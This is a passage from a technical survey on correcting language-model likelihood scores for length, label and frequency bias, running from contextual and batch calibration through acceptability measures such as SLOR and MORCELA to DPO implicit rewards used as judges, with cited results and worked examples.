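*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) tested a length correction and PMI on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one set of questions the correct option was the shorter one, and in the other it was the longer one. The length correction divided the log-probability by $n^{\alpha}$, where an exponent of 0 gives the raw score and 1 gives the average. Both corrections raised accuracy when the shorter option was correct and lowered it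 when the longer option was, and average accuracy rose only slightly or fell.

The direction of that result is odd, since dividing a negative number by a larger length normally helps the longer option. The split is still useful because a single accuracy figure would have hidden most of the change.

### Labels with more than one token

Length bias also affects classification, where the options are category names. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, had Llama 3.1 8B sort questions from Yahoo by topic. With raw scores, the model chose short labels such as "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging the scores per token over-corrected, as in the simple model above, and the model chose "Business & Finance" too often. "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the label's average.

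Their method, *normalized contextual calibration*, combines length normalization with a content-free input:

1. Compute the label's probability after the real input and take its $n$th root, where $n$ is the label's token count. The result is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
2. Compute the same quantity after five placeholders, including an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum", and average the results.
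3. Divide the first figure by the second, and choose the label with the highest ratio.

With a single placeholder $x_\varnothing$, the logarithm of that ratio is

$$\frac{\log P(y \mid x) - \log P(y \mid x_\varnothing)}{n},$$

which is a PMI-style score per token. The placeholder corrects for the predictability of "Finance" after "Business &", because the word is just as predictable when the input is empty.

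The researchers tested four models of six to eight billion parameters on eight datasets, with five worked examples in each prompt. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, measured by macro-F1. For each label, this metric combines the share of the model's predictions of that label that are correct with the share of the label's true cases that the model finds. It then averages the results over all labels.

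| Dataset | Raw | Length-normalized | Calibrated only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 83.8% | 85.3% | 84.0% | 78.0% |
| SST-5 (5 levels of sentiment) | 42.3% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 38.2% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | 83.4% | 80.0% | 1.0% | 92.5% |
| Banking77 (77 types of bank query) | 37.8% | 36.3% | 0.1% | 59.5% |
| Average of all eight datasets | 54.2% | 54.7% | 15.4% | 63.5% |

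On average, length normalization alone gained almost nothing over raw scoring, while the combination gained 9.3 points. The combination did worse than raw scoring on AG News and SST-5. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these datasets have so few labels that the five worked examples covered all of them. The examples had probably reduced the bias, and a further adjustment made the results worse.

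Calibration without length normalization failed badly. It scored 1.0% on DBPedia, about what a classifier would get by giving every input the same label if the categories were equally common. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain that short labels have high probabilities after a placeholder, so dividing by those probabilities penalizes short labels too much.

A ratio compounds over tokens. If the real input doubles the probability of every token, a two-token label gains a factor of 4 and a six-token label gains a factor of 64. PMI has the same weakness in principle, although it raised accuracy on many of the datasets Holtzman and colleagues tested. Subtracting a second score for the same text therefore may not remove the effect of length.

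Contextual calibration originally scored only the first token of each label, so the collapse doesn't count against that version of the method. Scoring only the first token avoids the length problem, but it can't distinguish "very positive" from "very negative" because both start with "very".

### Checking the adjustment against human ratings

A multiple-choice test shows only whether the right option scored highest, so it gives little information about how large a correction should be. Research on sentence *acceptability*, or how natural a sentence sounds, allows a finer check. Linguists measure acceptability directly by asking native speakers to rate sentences on a numerical scale, then compare the ratings with a model's log-probabilities. The ratings depend much less on length and word frequency than the log-probabilities do.

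The standard correction is the *syntactic log-odds ratio* (SLOR). Pauls and Klein introduced it in 2012 for a different task, and Lau, Clark and Lappin applied it to acceptability in 2017. For a sentence $S$ of $|S|$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{SLOR}(S) = \frac{\log P_m(S) - \log P_u(S)}{|S|},$$

where $P_m$ is the model's probability and $P_u$ is the unigram probability. SLOR has the same form as normalized contextual calibration, with word frequencies in place of the placeholder. The subtraction is meant to cancel the effect of rare words, and the division to cancel the effect of length.

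Lappin (2026) recounts in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that the 2017 study collected ratings of sentences in several languages, including sentences that machine translation had made slightly unnatural. SLOR was the most successful scoring function the researchers tried. The best model, a recurrent neural network, reached a correlation of 0.53 with the ratings.

*Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (Jing, Kelly and Reitter, 2019) compared SLOR with a score that subtracts word frequency but doesn't divide by length, using 744 sentences from essays by learners of English. Dividing by length made the predictions worse for all the language models. Both scores also included a penalty for misspellings and used rescaled probabilities, so the comparison isolates the effect of dividing by length but doesn't test SLOR in its standard form.

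The frequency correction also made scores worse in some of their tests. In one, they predicted ratings from how similar in meaning each word was to the rest of the sentence. The best such score, with the misspelling penalty, had a correlation of 0.449 with the ratings. Subtracting word frequency lowered this to 0.356, while multiplying by word frequency raised it to 0.464. Rare words in learners' essays may often be wrong words, in which case their rarity is partly a sign of lower quality.

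Later models also changed which correction worked best. Lappin reports that in a 2020 study, the language models BERT and XLNet reached correlations of 0.70 to 0.74 with a function called PenLP, which corrects for length alone:

$$\mathrm{PenLP}(S) = \frac{\log P(S)}{\big((5+|S|)/6\big)^{0.8}}.$$

PenLP adjusts for length less strongly than a per-token average does. When a sentence grows from 10 to 20 tokens, PenLP's divisor increases by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 2. These models did best with a milder length correction and no frequency correction. However, they read text in both directions, unlike the models used in most likelihood scoring.

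### Fitting the coefficients to the ratings

SLOR assumes that word frequency deserves the same weight as the model's log-probability, and that dividing by length is enough to deal with length. Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, tested both assumptions by estimating the adjustments from human ratings. Their score, MORCELA, is

$$\mathrm{MORCELA}(S) = \frac{p - \beta u + \gamma}{\ell},$$

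where $p$ is the sentence's log-probability, $u$ is its unigram log-probability and $\ell$ is its length in tokens. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much of the frequency effect to subtract, much as $\lambda$ does for the prior. The constant $\gamma$ adjusts the treatment of length. Setting $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$ gives SLOR.

The researchers estimated $\beta$ and $\gamma$ by fitting a linear regression that predicts the rating from $p/\ell$, $u/\ell$ and $1/\ell$. Dividing the coefficients on $u/\ell$ and $1/\ell$ by the coefficient on $p/\ell$ gives $-\beta$ and $\gamma$, respectively. The data were 1,450 English example sentences from a linguistics journal, which native speakers had rated from 1 to 7. The researchers used five-fold cross-validation, each time fitting the regression on four-fifths of the sentences and testing it on the rest. They did this separately for each model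 in two families of base models, Pythia (up to 12 billion parameters) and OPT (up to 30 billion).

MORCELA matched the ratings better than SLOR for every model. The largest gain in correlation was 0.17, for the two largest Pythia models. Ratings from two random halves of the human raters correlated at 0.86, which is a rough ceiling for any score. The gain closed 46% of the gap between SLOR and that ceiling.

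The fitted values show that SLOR over-corrects in two ways.

The constant $\gamma$ was positive for every model, which raises the scores of short sentences relative to long ones. Dividing by length alone had therefore favored long sentences too much. The same correction works in the simple model of a difficult first token, where adding 3.5 to both totals before dividing gives −0.5 for both the two-token and six-token answers. A positive constant may be needed to match the ratings because early words in a sentence have less context to make them predictable.

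**Word frequency.** The coefficient $\beta$, which sets the size of the frequency correction, was below 1 for every model. It generally fell as models became larger and matched the ratings better, but all of them still needed a substantial correction.

The length constant $\gamma$ mattered more than $\beta$. Fitting $\beta$ alone brought little or no gain over SLOR, while fitting $\gamma$ alone matched the full method for the smallest Pythia models. The benefit of fitting both grew with model size, and even statistical criteria that penalize extra coefficients favored fitting both for all but one model.

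Tjuatja and colleagues trace the fall in $\beta$ to how well models predict rare words in context. For example, the name of a chemical compound is rare in general but fairly likely in a chemistry paper, and a model that uses context well will give it a reasonable probability there. On about 100 million tokens, they measured how steeply each Pythia model's predictions worsened as tokens became rarer. Models with a gentler decline generally had a lower $\beta$ and matched the human ratings better.

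An invented five-token sentence shows what this means for a fixed coefficient. Suppose its log-probability is −30 under both a weak and a strong model, and its unigram log-probability is −45, so its SLOR is 3.0. Replacing a common word with an equally natural rare one lowers the unigram log-probability to −50. If the weak model's log-probability also falls by 5, to −35, SLOR stays at 3.0, as intended. The strong model predicts the rare word better from context, so its log-probability falls only to −32, and its SLOR rises to 3.6 just because the word is rarer. With $\beta = 0.4$, the strong model's score would not have changed.

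A fixed coefficient can therefore distort comparisons between models. In these experiments the difference between SLOR and MORCELA grew with model size, so SLOR understated how much better the larger models were. The weights that *Coherence boosting* fitted to multiple-choice questions also tended to be smaller for larger models. Those weights apply to the answer's score after a shortened prompt, not to word frequency, but both results suggest that a full correction suits weaker models better.

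The trend may not hold for current models, since the largest model in the acceptability study had 30 billion parameters and none had instruction tuning. Tjuatja and colleagues also expect the exact values to change with larger and more varied data. The coefficients may not carry over to grading answers either, because a false sentence can sound natural. To fit coefficients for correctness, an evaluator needs a set of answers already known to be correct or incorrect, and has to repeat the fit for each new model.

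## Measuring label bias on an empty input

Contextual calibration applies when every item has the same few possible labels, such as "Positive" and "Negative". A content-free input favors none of them, so any difference in their probabilities on that input is bias. Dividing each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the content-free input should cancel this bias. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues introduced the method in *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) after finding that GPT-3's accuracy depended heavily on details of the prompt that should not matter.

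### Three label biases

Zhao and colleagues mostly used *few-shot* prompts, in which a handful of worked examples, each with its label, came before the item to classify. On the film reviews of SST-2, reordering four examples could change the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to three biases.

**Majority label bias** is a model's tendency to favor answers that appear often in the examples. In a test of factual recall, 50.2% of the model's answers repeated one of the four example answers, when only 24.7% should have.

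**Recency bias** is the model's tendency to predict answers that appear near the end of the prompt. When the prompt contained three positive reviews followed by one negative review, the model labelled nearly 90% of a balanced test set negative, so the last example outweighed the three positive ones.

**Common token bias** is a model's tendency to favor words that are frequent in its training text. GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist" on DBPedia, even though the categories are equally common in that dataset. How often GPT-3 predicted a category had a correlation of 0.67 with how common the category's name is on the web.

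Later studies found these patterns less regular. *Beyond Performance* (Reif and Schwartz, 2024) varied the balance of labels among eight examples, using models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The balance made little difference unless more than three-quarters of the examples had the same label. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) examined 14 cases in which a model gave almost every input the same label and the two label words clearly differed in frequency. The model preferred the more common word in only seven of them. But contextual calibration doesn't depend on these explanations, because it measures the combined bias whatever its causes.

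Contextual calibration depends on the bias being a roughly constant shift. Zhao and colleagues give an SST-2 prompt for which GPT-3 over-predicted "Positive". Raising the probability threshold for that label from 50% to 68% gave 94% accuracy. Finding that threshold normally requires labelled data, but contextual calibration tries to estimate it without any.

### Contextual calibration step by step

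1. Keep the instructions and worked examples, but replace the item to classify with "N/A". Record the probability of each label, rescaled so that the labels sum to one.
2. Do the same with "[MASK]" and with an empty string, and average the three results.
3. For a real input, divide each label's probability by its average from step 2.
4. Rescale the results to sum to one, and choose the label with the highest value.

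Writing $C$ for the instructions and examples, and $e_1, e_2, e_3$ for the placeholders, the corrected probability is

$$q(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x, C)\,/\,\bar p(y)}{\sum_{y'} P(y' \mid x, C)\,/\,\bar p(y')}, \qquad \bar p(y) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} P(y \mid e_j, C).$$

Step 4 makes the results readable as probabilities but doesn't change which label scores highest. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that labels with several tokens also need a length correction.

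In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, the prompt contains a negative review ("Subpar acting") and a positive one ("Beautiful film"). Given "N/A" as the next review, GPT-3 assigned 61.8% to "Positive" and 38.2% to "Negative". Suppose that a real review then gets 55% positive, an invented figure, and that "N/A" is the only placeholder. Dividing each label's probability by its "N/A" probability gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 for "Positive" and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18 for "Negative". Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 43% and 57%, so the label changes to "Negative" because the review made "Positive" less likely than "N/A" did.

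The choice of placeholder affects how much calibration helps. On SST-2 with one worked example, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration and 79.0% with the standard three placeholders. Single placeholders gave between 69.1% (for "the") and 79.4% (for "the man."), and strings of random letters did about as well as the standard three. Every placeholder improved accuracy, but an evaluator would need labelled data to know which one to pick.

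The table shows accuracy for the largest GPT-3.

| Dataset | No examples: raw | No examples: calibrated | Eight examples: raw | Eight examples: calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 43.9% | 73.9% | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| TREC | 47.4% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 66.9% |
| CommitmentBank | 30.4% | 48.2% | 59.6% | 65.0% |
| RTE | 57.8% | 57.8% | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| SST-2 | 71.6% | 75.8% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| DBPedia | 22.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
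| Average | 45.5% | 62.1% | 71.4% | 77.3% |

The average gain from calibration was 16.6 points with no examples and 5.9 points with eight. A prompt with no examples cannot cause majority label or recency bias, so the 16.6-point gain must come from correcting for the label words and the wording of the prompt. On AG News, calibration came close to the best accuracy Zhao and colleagues got by fitting the label weights to labelled data.

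### How it differs from PMI

When contextual calibration uses a single placeholder, it is PMI with the placeholder in place of the question. *Gen-Z* (2023), a paper on text classification, treats the two methods as the same, but they differ in two practical ways.

In contextual calibration, all items share the same labels, so the evaluator measures the baseline once per prompt and subtracts the same amount from a given label's score on every item. PMI needs a separate prior for each answer option, so it suits tests whose answers change from question to question, as Holtzman and colleagues point out. A judge's grades from 1 to 5 are also a fixed set of labels, so contextual calibration can apply to them.

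The evaluator keeps the worked examples in the prompt when measuring the baseline on an empty input, so the baseline includes any majority label or recency bias from those examples. A bare stub such as "the answer is:" would capture only the model's preference for certain label words in that position.

Holtzman and colleagues compared PMI with contextual calibration on five datasets and two sizes of GPT-3, with no worked examples in the prompts. PMI had higher accuracy in nine of the ten comparisons. But they took the contextual calibration figures from Zhao and colleagues, whose prompts gave very different raw scores. For the largest GPT-3 on AG News, raw accuracy was 75.4% in Holtzman and colleagues' setup and 43.9% in Zhao and colleagues'. PMI lowered the first score by 0.7 points and contextual calibration raised the second by 30, which left PMI 0.8 points ahead. The comparison therefore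 provides little evidence of which correction is better, and it leaves out the few-shot prompts for which Zhao and colleagues designed contextual calibration.

A baseline measured with the examples in place also applies only to that exact prompt. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) tests whether reversing a list of labels changes a model's answers, and it measures a new "N/A" baseline for each order. *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning* (2025) warns that estimating a separate prior for every query can take too much computation, but that ignoring how the prior varies can lower accuracy.

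### Random words from the task's own texts

A placeholder such as "N/A" contains none of the vocabulary of the texts to be classified, so it cannot reveal any bias caused by those words. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, call this *domain-label bias*. They tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, on tweets labelled "hate" or "neutral". The model showed no preference between the labels when given random English words, but it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 when given random words from the tweets, even though the two labels were about equally common in the data.

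Their *domain-context calibration* replaces the placeholder with random words from the task's own unlabelled texts. Each string $r_j$ has as many words as an average input, and the method averages over $M = 20$ strings:

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \frac{P(y \mid x, C)}{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} P(y \mid r_j, C)}.$$

The method assumes that a jumble of the task's words isn't evidence for any particular label, so an unbiased model would give all labels equal probability. This assumption is reasonable for the tweets. But if most texts in a dataset belonged to one class, their vocabulary might be real evidence for that class, and the correction would remove some useful information.

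Fei and colleagues report that, with eight worked examples, domain-context calibration raised macro-F1 by an average of 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3 across 24 datasets. The gains were largest on datasets with the strongest domain-label bias. On three such tweet datasets, GPT-J averaged 50.8% with raw scores, 48.4% with contextual calibration and 64.2% with domain-context calibration.

Part of the gain came from dropping "N/A". On film and product reviews, calibrating GPT-J with "N/A" left it slightly biased toward "positive", and a longer run of "N/A" increased the bias. Random English words did not have that effect, but longer inputs needed longer random strings.

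Another option is to choose labels with no connection to the topic. Renaming "neutral" and "hate" as "X" and "Y" removed the domain-label bias. But the original names gave the best results after domain-context calibration, presumably because their meaning helps the model once the bias is gone.

### Averaging over real inputs

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, do without artificial inputs. They average each label's score over a batch of $M$ real, unlabelled test items, and subtract the average:

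$$S(y) = \log P(y \mid x, C) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log P(y \mid x_i, C).$$

Estimating label bias from the test items needs no extra runs, because the model has to score them anyway. Around 10 items were enough for strong results. If items arrive gradually, the evaluator can keep a running average.

Zhou and colleagues tested Google's PaLM 2 on 13 tasks, most of which involve comparing two pieces of text. The table shows average accuracy with one worked example per label.

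| Model | Raw | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S (small) | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L (large) | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Contextual calibration lowered the smaller model's average accuracy partly because "N/A" is not neutral in tasks that compare two sentences. Zhou and colleagues used labelled data to fit a weight on the batch correction, similar to the weight $\lambda$ on the prior, but this raised the smaller model's average accuracy by only one more point.

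Batch calibration assumes that the labels are about equally common in the batch. Suppose a model classifies ten reviews perfectly. Its *log-odds*, the log-probability of "Positive" minus that of "Negative", are +3 for four positive reviews, +1 for four more, and −2 for two negative ones. The average is +1.2, and batch calibration subtracts it from each review's log-odds. The four reviews at +1 fall to −0.2 and are misclassified as negative, so accuracy drops from 100% to 60%. The average was high because most of the reviews really were positive. In a balanced batch with two reviews at +3, two at +1 and four at −2, the average would be zero and subtracting it would change nothing.

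Label imbalance may have affected some of the results. Batch calibration lowered the larger PaLM 2's accuracy on two paraphrase-detection tests, from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. Roughly two-thirds of the items in each test have the same label. But batch calibration raised the smaller model's accuracy on both tests, so imbalance can't be the whole explanation.

Another drawback is that an item's label can depend on which other items happen to be in the batch.

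### Instruction-tuned models and labelled baselines

Most of the early results come from base models. Reif and Schwartz tested ten models, five base and five instruction-tuned, on 279 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They measured bias partly by how much a model's accuracy differed from label to label. Instruction tuning and more worked examples both reduced these differences, but substantial bias remained in every setting.

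Contextual calibration helped the Llama 2 base models little or not at all, and it made the instruction-tuned versions more biased and often less accurate. Domain-context calibration helped when the prompt had few or no examples, but it mostly failed to help tuned models when the prompt had eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suggest that tuned models are rarely trained on placeholders or jumbled words, so their response to such inputs may be a poor measure of their bias on real ones.

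Their alternative measures the bias on the worked examples already in the prompt. *Leave-one-out calibration* removes one example at a time, so that the model cannot copy its label, and has the model classify it using the rest. If $D_\ell$ is the set of examples with true label $\ell$, and $C_{-i}$ is the prompt without example $i$, the baseline for $K$ labels is

$$\bar p(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell} \frac{1}{|D_\ell|} \sum_{i \in D_\ell} P(y \mid x_i, C_{-i}).$$

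Averaging within each label first gives every label equal weight, even if the examples are unbalanced. With eight or 16 examples, this method was clearly more accurate and less biased than the two older ones.

Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, apply the same idea to a separate set of about 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers of each correct answer. They average the log-probability of each label over this set and subtract that average from the label's score on all other questions. Because the set is balanced, an imbalance in the test items doesn't change the baseline. Unlike contextual and batch calibration, the method needs labelled questions.

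Bhatt and Ivanova compared the three methods on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, with two worked examples in the prompt. The table averages their results by question type and gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

| Questions | Version | Raw accuracy | Contextual | Batch | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no (4 datasets) | Base | 69.5% | +9.3 | +13.3 | +14.0 |
| Yes or no | Tuned | 81.7% | +1.7 | +1.7 | +2.1 |
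| Three labels for how two sentences relate (2 datasets) | Base | 49.1% | +10.2 | +6.6 | +7.7 |
| Three labels for how two sentences relate | Tuned | 56.6% | +2.8 | +2.9 | +4.2 |
| Letters A to D (4 subject areas of MMLU) | Base | 60.7% | −11.0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Letters A to D | Tuned | 64.6% | −0.9 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

RBCorr and batch calibration performed similarly, and neither much improved the tuned model, which had less bias to begin with. Contextual calibration did best on the base model's three-label questions but badly on its lettered ones. On humanities questions, for instance, it raised the base model's score on Bhatt and Ivanova's bias measure from 0.125 to 0.534, where 0 means the model uses all four letters equally and 0.75 means it always picks the same one.

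They also tested whether a correction measured in one setting works in another, counting a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of those between models or between prompts. An evaluator therefore has to measure the bias again whenever the model, dataset or prompt changes.

### What a constant shift can and cannot repair

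Guo and Yuan show that, for two labels, all these corrections choose the first label if its log-odds against the second exceed a reference point $c$. The methods differ only in how they estimate $c$. The "N/A" input in the example above gives $c = \log(0.618/0.382) = 0.48$.

They compared several estimates on 86 combinations of a model and a pair of label words, each with eight balanced examples in the prompt. In 45 of these, the model had *collapsed*, giving at least 80% of inputs the same label while its accuracy stayed near chance. Contextual and domain-context calibration each repaired 16 of the 45. A PMI-style correction, which subtracted the score for the same input without the examples, repaired four. This is consistent with the argument for keeping the examples in the baseline.

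The bias measured on placeholders often had the right direction but was too small. In the most severe cases, contextual calibration never worked when the shift on placeholders was less than 55% of the average shift on real inputs.

Batch calibration restored a balanced mix of labels in all 45 cases, which is almost guaranteed when the test inputs are balanced, as they were here. Accuracy recovered in only 36 of them. In the other nine, the corrected scores contained no information about the input, so the labels were balanced but no more accurate than guessing. Three of the five models were diffusion models, which fill in masked text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Contextual calibration did somewhat better on the other two, repairing 10 of 19 cases.

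In *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025) explain why subtracting a constant can correct only part of a model's error. By Bayes' rule, the gap between the model's log-odds and the true log-odds has two parts. A constant can correct the part that comes from wrong assumptions about how common each label is, because that part is the same for every input. The rest comes from misjudging how well the input fits each label, and it varies from input to input.

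Suppose a model gets 30% of a balanced two-label test right because it tends to score positive inputs lower than negative ones. Moving the threshold can raise accuracy to about 50%, for example by giving every input the same label, while reversing the model's answers would raise it to 70%.

Gundem and colleagues therefore fit a slope as well as a constant. If $m(x)$ is the model's log-odds, the corrected value is $w\,m(x) + b$, and a negative $w$ reverses the model's preference. To fit $w$ and $b$, they hold out some of the worked examples and have the model classify them using the others. On the five-level sentiment dataset SST-5, this raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with eight examples to 44%, compared with about 25% for methods that only shift the scores. The fitted slope was negative, so the model's scores contained information about sentiment, but their direction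 was reversed.

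## The implicit reward learned by direct preference optimization

The corrections described so far mostly compare one model's scores under two prompts. The implicit reward instead subtracts a reference model's score from a preference-trained model's score for the same prompt and response. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derived this difference from a standard training objective, which gives it a firmer theoretical basis than PMI or contextual calibration. When used to judge responses, however, it has usually been less accurate than an explicit reward model.

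### From a penalized reward to a log-ratio

Before direct preference optimization (DPO), developers usually trained on preferences in two stages. They fitted an explicit reward model to pairs of responses that people had ranked. Then they used reinforcement learning to make the language model produce responses with high rewards. Because a reward model is reliable only on responses similar to its training data, the second stage includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model $\pi_{\rm ref}$. For a prompt $x$, the trained model $\pi$ should maximize

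$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)} \right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and the average is over the trained model's own responses. The average of the log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

This objective has an exact solution. Define

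$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x)$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_r$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum, zero, only when $\pi = \pi_r$, so $\pi_r$ maximizes the objective. It multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies one response's odds against another by about 2.7.

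Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly, because it is a sum over every possible response. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences says that people prefer $y^+$ to $y^-$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels. The result is the DPO loss:

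$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y^- \mid x)} \right).$$

The DPO loss is the usual loss for training an explicit reward model, except that a scaled log-ratio, the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's output. So DPO fits a reward and trains the language model in one step, without reinforcement learning.

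If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and training reaches the optimum, subtracting the reference score recovers the reward behind the preferences exactly, apart from a constant for each prompt. PMI has no comparable guarantee. The recovered reward still reflects what the raters preferred, so if they preferred long answers, even a perfect implicit reward will score long answers higher.

### Comparisons across prompts

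The constant $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancels between two responses to the same prompt, but not between responses to different prompts. Suppose that an easy prompt and a hard prompt each have only two possible responses, that the reference model assigns equal probability to the two responses to each prompt, and that $\beta = 0.1$. Both responses to the easy prompt are good, and both responses to the hard prompt are bad.

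| Prompt | Response | True reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Better | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Easy | Worse | 0.9 | −0.06 |
| Hard | Better | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Hard | Worse | 0.0 | −0.06 |

The implicit reward preserves the gap of 0.1 between the two responses to each prompt but loses the difference in reward between prompts. It ranks the better response to the hard prompt, whose true reward is 0.1, above the worse response to the easy prompt, whose true reward is 0.9.

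Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal model, so more training data of the same kind would not determine that function. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) likewise shows that the implicit reward recovers an explicit reward only up to such a function. The pairwise loss does not determine this function for an explicit reward model either. An evaluator can use either kind of reward to choose among answers to one question, but the training gives no basis for a fixed passing mark across many questions.

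### Using the log-ratio as a judge

Suppose a DPO-trained model gives a detailed reply a log-probability of −40, and its reference model gives it −45. A stock reply to the same prompt gets −30 and −31. With $\beta = 0.1$, the implicit rewards are

$$0.1 \times (-40 + 45) = 0.5 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.1 \times (-30 + 31) = 0.1.$$

The trained model is about 22,000 times as likely to produce the stock reply as the detailed one, so raw likelihood ranks the stock reply first. The implicit reward ranks the detailed reply first because preference training raised its probability by a larger factor. Familiar phrasing makes the stock reply more likely under both the trained and reference models, and subtracting the reference model's log-probability removes the shared part of that advantage.

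The main attraction is convenience. Anyone who has a DPO-trained model and its reference model already has a judge, with no extra output layer to train. The same model can write responses and grade them. The reward is also a sum over tokens,

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})}{\pi_{\rm ref}(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})},$$

so stopping the sum early gives a score for an unfinished response, such as the first steps of a proof. Explicit reward models can score partial responses too, by applying the output layer at an intermediate position. And the implicit reward has a running cost of its own, because every response needs a pass through two language models.

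A good response can have a negative implicit reward. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, so training can widen the gap while making both responses less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the preferred response falls from −45 under the reference model to −50 after training, and that of the rejected response falls from −45 to −60. With β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are −0.5 and −1.5, which rank the two correctly even though both are negative.

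DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses, an effect called *likelihood displacement*, and some variants try to prevent this. DPO+SFT also trains the model directly on preferred responses, while DPOP penalizes any fall in their probability. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) measured how well the resulting implicit rewards ranked responses on one dataset from training and two others. DPO+SFT and DPOP lost more ranking accuracy than the other methods tested, so keeping good responses probable is evidently a separate goal from ranking responses well.

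### Accuracy on unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward on three instruction-tuned models of two to seven billion parameters. They trained each on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets.

On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit reward model and the implicit reward were about equally accurate, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other datasets, the explicit model was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, but by a modest margin. Across five sets of experiments with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at most.

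The other datasets differed in both their prompts and their responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the prompts and had a different model write new answers, which GPT-4 then ranked. The explicit reward model did better in both tests.

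Small differences in accuracy can matter more when a reward guides further training. In *iterative DPO*, a model writes new responses, a reward ranks them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs. Lin and colleagues started with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model that, after one round of DPO, had a length-adjusted win rate of 10.1% against GPT-4. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9% with an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with the implicit reward. This result comes from a single small model, so the size of the difference may not carry over to others.

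### Does a judge have to learn to write?

One explanation for the gap is that an implicit reward is harder to learn. Raising a response's implicit reward means raising its probability, so the model seems to be learning to produce good responses as well as recognize them, while an explicit reward model only has to recognize them. In many tasks, producing a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

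Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, reject this explanation. They prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if the total probability of correct responses grows by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 2.7. A model that initially answers correctly once in a billion attempts could then have an implicit reward that scores every correct response above every incorrect one, yet still answer correctly less than three times in a billion.

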